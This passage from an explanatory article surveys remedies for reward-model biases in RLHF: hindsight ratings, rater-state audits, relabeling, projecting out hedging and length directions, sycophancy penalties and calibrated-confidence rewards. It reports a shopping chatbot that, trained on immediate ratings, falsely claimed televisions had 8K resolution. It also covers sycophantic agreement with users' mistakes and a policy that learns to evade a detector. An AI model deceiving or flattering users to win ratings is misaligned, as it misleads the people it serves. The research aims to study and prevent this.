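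They tested this with a shopping chatbot that could see the features of three products. The customer had a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution. The customer's outcome was −1 for buying something that didn't meet the requirement and 0 for buying nothing. For a suitable purchase, it was the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price the customer paid. During training, a language model played both the customer and the rater.

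When the researchers trained the chatbot on immediate ratings, satisfaction rose while outcomes got worse. In one example, it claimed that two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did. The researchers then had 200 people use either this chatbot or one trained on hindsight ratings. Participants rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5 before and after buyers learned whether the product met the requirement.

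| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating in hindsight | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average outcome | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A developer who looked only at immediate ratings would have seen almost no difference between the two chatbots.

Shopping suits this method because whether a television has 8K resolution can be checked. Customers who bought nothing learned nothing more, so they couldn't mark down a chatbot for talking them out of a suitable product. Liang and colleagues point out that the policy can't gain by misleading a simulator that never sees the conversation, but the simulator can still be wrong. If it wrongly treats twelve paracetamol tablets as a safe dose, it will rate advice to take them favorably.

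Other researchers want to base feedback on real consequences. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) proposes collecting users' judgments over time, and *Long-term Measurements* (2026) suggests turning long-term effects, such as the loss of a user's skills, into training feedback. *Position* (2026) argues that ratings from a single session put too much weight on immediate comfort. These proposals have not been tested. They would require following people for weeks or months, which would obviously intrude on their privacy, and it would be hard to tell how much of the outcome was due to the assistant.

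### Auditing the raters' own state

A rater's own condition may also affect their judgments. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that people under sustained strain, for example from reading distressing material, may come to prefer responses that validate feelings immediately and unconditionally. They call such a lasting change a rater state shift. If many raters shift in the same direction, collecting more ratings will not average out the effect.

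In one of their illustrations, strained raters provide 20% of the ratings and are 15 percentage points more likely to choose the validating response. This raises the overall preference for validation by 3 points, so raters who would otherwise be evenly split choose it 53% of the time, which implies a reward gap of 0.12. With β at 3, ideal training would then raise the share of validating responses from 50% to 59%.

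The proposed audit has two parts. A developer with access to raters' records could check whether their preferences change with time on the task or with exposure to distressing material. The second part requires only a finished model. Auditors would give it 200 prompts, split equally among trauma, loneliness, neutral questions and borderline safety requests, and measure how soon and how strongly it validates the user. If the hypothesis is right, validation will be unusually strong in response to distress but not to neutral questions.

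Nobody has shown that strain affects preference ratings in this way. The evidence of strain comes mostly from content moderation and safety labeling, and the most direct test needs rater records that companies do not publish. The planned pilot compares three training stages of an open model. It can test the measurements but not the effect of human strain, because GPT-4o supplied the preference ratings for the model's newly generated comparisons. If the hypothesis is right, better support and limits on distressing work would improve both the data and raters' lives.

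### Relabeling the choices

Developers can also correct ratings they already have. Arena voters tended to prefer unsafe help over refusals, so Movva and colleagues reversed the recorded choice in up to 1,000 of the clearest cases and trained a reward model on the result. Its accuracy on the safety questions in RewardBench 2, a test for reward models, rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, where guessing would score 25%. Accuracy on other tasks, such as mathematics and following instructions, did not change significantly.

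This is a large gain from few changes, but the reward model still failed more than half of the safety questions, and the researchers did not train a policy on it. Relabeling also replaces the voters' judgment with the developer's, which is easy to defend when voters rewarded dangerous help but harder when they liked a joke.

The same approach would take more work for hedging. If a developer reversed every pair in which a confident answer beat a hedged one, the reward model would learn to favor hedging even when the answer is certain. The developer should reverse only those in which the confident answer was wrong, and someone would have to check the answers to find them.

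### Removing a direction from the reward model

Fein and colleagues correct the reward model after training. A reward model converts a prompt and response into a long list of numbers, called a hidden state, and calculates the score from it. To find the direction that represents hedging, the researchers collect the states for many answers with and without "I'm not entirely sure". They subtract the average state of the direct answers from the average state of the hedged ones, and scale the result to a length of 1. If this direction is *p* and a new response has state *h*, the corrected state is

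corrected *h* = *h* − (*p* · *h*) × *p*

The product *p* · *h* measures how far the state extends in the hedging direction. As a made-up example, suppose the state is (3, 4), where the first number represents hedging and the second represents correctness. Removing the hedging direction, (1, 0), leaves (0, 4). This keeps the information about correctness but prevents the score from depending on the hedge.

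The correction reduced the penalty for hedging in all five reward models. The models still scored the direct version higher when they had identified the right answer, but they now scored the hedged version higher when they had not. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 stayed at 70.1%. The same method also reduced biases towards length and answer position, though average accuracy fell to 69.3% in each case.

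Removing a direction can also remove useful information. For explicit labels such as "confidence: high", the correction roughly doubled the link between one Skywork model's preferred label and its accuracy, from 0.18 to 0.39, but cut it from 0.35 to 0.13 for another. Removing only half of the direction avoided that loss.

This problem is worse for sycophancy. The researchers could not reduce agreement with users' mistakes without reducing agreement with their correct statements or causing other problems, because the model's representation of agreement overlaps with useful information. If agreement in the made-up example points in the direction (0.6, 0.8), removing it from (3, 4) leaves (0, 0), which also erases the information about correctness. A hedge is easier to isolate because the same phrase can precede any answer, whereas agreeing with a user about a fact usually changes the answer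 itself. Fein and colleagues argue that a particular language model's style is also too entangled with content for a simple correction.

### When a correction for length goes too far

Developers had already tried to stop reward models from favoring long answers by selecting the training data carefully. Fein and colleagues tested reward models on school mathematics problems. They compared wrong solutions (184 words on average) with two correct versions, one concise (171 words) and one longer (477 words). The older OpenAssistant model favored the longer version, as expected, but several newer models penalized it and sometimes preferred a short wrong solution to a long correct one.

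The researchers want length to make no difference between answers that are equally correct. They don't try to make scores unrelated to length overall, since longer answers are sometimes better. Their method therefore had to be able to raise the correlation between length and reward as well as lower it. On RewardBench 2, it lowered the correlation from 0.61 to 0.07 for the OpenAssistant model. For Skywork's Llama model, which had penalized length, it raised the correlation slightly, from 0.27 to 0.31.

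Other methods also show why shorter answers are a poor measure of success. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) found that an earlier method, ODIN, mainly moved preferences towards medium-length answers. In *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025), a stronger correction made the reward model rank shorter responses higher, which is an improvement only if the longer responses were no better.

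Developers need to know how much people like a feature when the content is the same. *Judging the Judges* (2026) tried to measure this for formatting such as headings and lists. Two people chose the formatted version in 57% of their verdicts on 30 pairs, while four of five AI judges chose it almost every time. The sample is too small for 57% to establish much about people's preferences, but those four judges clearly favored formatting more than these two readers did.

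### Penalizing agreement with mistakes

Another option is to change the reward during training. Shapira and colleagues subtract a penalty from responses that agree with a user's false belief, leaving agreement with true beliefs alone. They calculate the smallest penalty that keeps training from making such agreement more common:

penalty = (1/β) × ln(*M*₁ / *M*₀), or 0 if this is negative

As before, *M*₁ is the average for agreeing responses and *M*₀ is the average for corrections. In the earlier invented example, where a few corrections score very high, a penalty of 0.79 keeps agreement at 50% when β is 0.5, and no penalty is needed when β is 2.

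Of the policies that meet this condition, the corrected policy is closest to the one ordinary training would produce, so it should keep as many of the other benefits of training as possible. But the correction only prevents agreement with users' mistakes from increasing. If the base policy already agrees with half of them, the corrected policy may too.

The method also needs a detector that recognizes both a false belief and agreement with it. Users often imply a belief without stating it, and a policy trained against an unreliable detector may learn to agree in ways the detector misses. Shapira and colleagues did not train a policy with their correction, but they cite 2024 experiments by Papadatos and Freedman in which subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward reduced sycophancy when the reward was used to select the best of several responses.

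### Rewarding honest confidence

When the right answer is known, training can reward a model for stating how likely it is to be right. A proper scoring rule is a way of scoring stated probabilities that gives the best average result to someone who states them honestly. The squared loss used earlier to show when honest hedging pays is one such rule, the Brier score. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, combine it with an ordinary reward for correctness:

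reward = *c* − (*q* − *c*)²

Here *c* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and *q* is the model's stated confidence, from 0 to 1. Suppose a model has a 70% chance of being right about the maximum dose of a medicine.

| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.40 |
| 70% | 0.91 | −0.49 | 0.49 |
| 50% | 0.75 | −0.25 | 0.45 |

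Stating 70% earns the highest average reward. If the reward depended only on correctness, the average would be 0.70 whatever confidence the model stated, so training would not favor stating confidence accurately.

The correctness term is also needed because, if training rewarded only honest confidence, a model could get a perfect score by giving an answer it knew to be wrong and stating 0% confidence. Under the combined formula, that strategy scores 0, which is less than 0.49. An honest model's average reward is the square of its chance of being right, so finding an answer more likely to be right always raises its average reward. Not every proper scoring rule has this advantage. If a logarithmic penalty replaced the squared one, an honest answer with a 50% chance of being right would average −0.19, which is worse than the 0 for a deliberately wrong answer.

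Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on questions that required combining facts from several paragraphs, some of which they had removed. The combined reward reduced the typical gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy to 0.03, from 0.37 with training on correctness alone. Accuracy was 62.1% with the combined reward and 63.0% with correctness alone. On six other sets of questions, the combined reward reduced the average gap from 0.46 to 0.21, but the model was still often overconfident.

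The model also wrote more, averaging 249 tokens per answer instead of 92, because it reasoned about its uncertainty. Leaving out that reasoning reduced the average to 113 tokens and kept the gap at 0.09. The main limitation is that someone must know the right answers. If hurried raters decide what counts as correct, a confident error they miss earns the full reward.

### Keeping warmth and clarity

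These remedies could also remove qualities worth keeping. A frightened person may need reassurance to take in instructions about the right dose, and a clear list can prevent a mistake. Users also have good reason to want an assistant that is pleasant to talk to. Fein and colleagues warn that crude corrections for sycophancy could suppress desirable agreement. Crude corrections could also suppress kindness.

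One solution is to reward manner only when the answer is correct. Suppose a correct answer earns 1.0 and warmth earns 0.8, as confidence did in the earlier example. If the reward model adds these up, a cold, correct answer beats a warm, wrong one by only 0.2. If warmth counts only for correct answers, the wrong one earns nothing and the difference becomes 1.0, while a warm, correct answer still earns 1.8. Warmth still adds to the reward, but it can't make up for an error. The method depends on checking correctness accurately, because a warm, wrong answer that passes the check would also earn 1.8.

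Separate groups of raters could also judge truth and manner from different versions of a response. One group would check its factual claims in plain wording, and the other would judge the kindness and clarity of the original. The plain version would have to keep every meaningful qualification, such as the lower limit for people with liver disease. Nobody has tested this full design, and it might not be enough, since Ibrahim's warm models made more errors even though no rater had rewarded them.

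Developers could also adapt the style of responses to each user. Movva and colleagues personalized a preference model only by whether each annotator preferred paragraphs or lists. Using up to 16 conversations per annotator, this slightly improved predictions of their other choices without adapting to their political views. A similar system could learn how much sympathy someone likes.

It would still have to separate sympathy from agreement. A user's preference for support is a good reason to offer more sympathy after a quarrel, but it has no bearing on whether the user was right.
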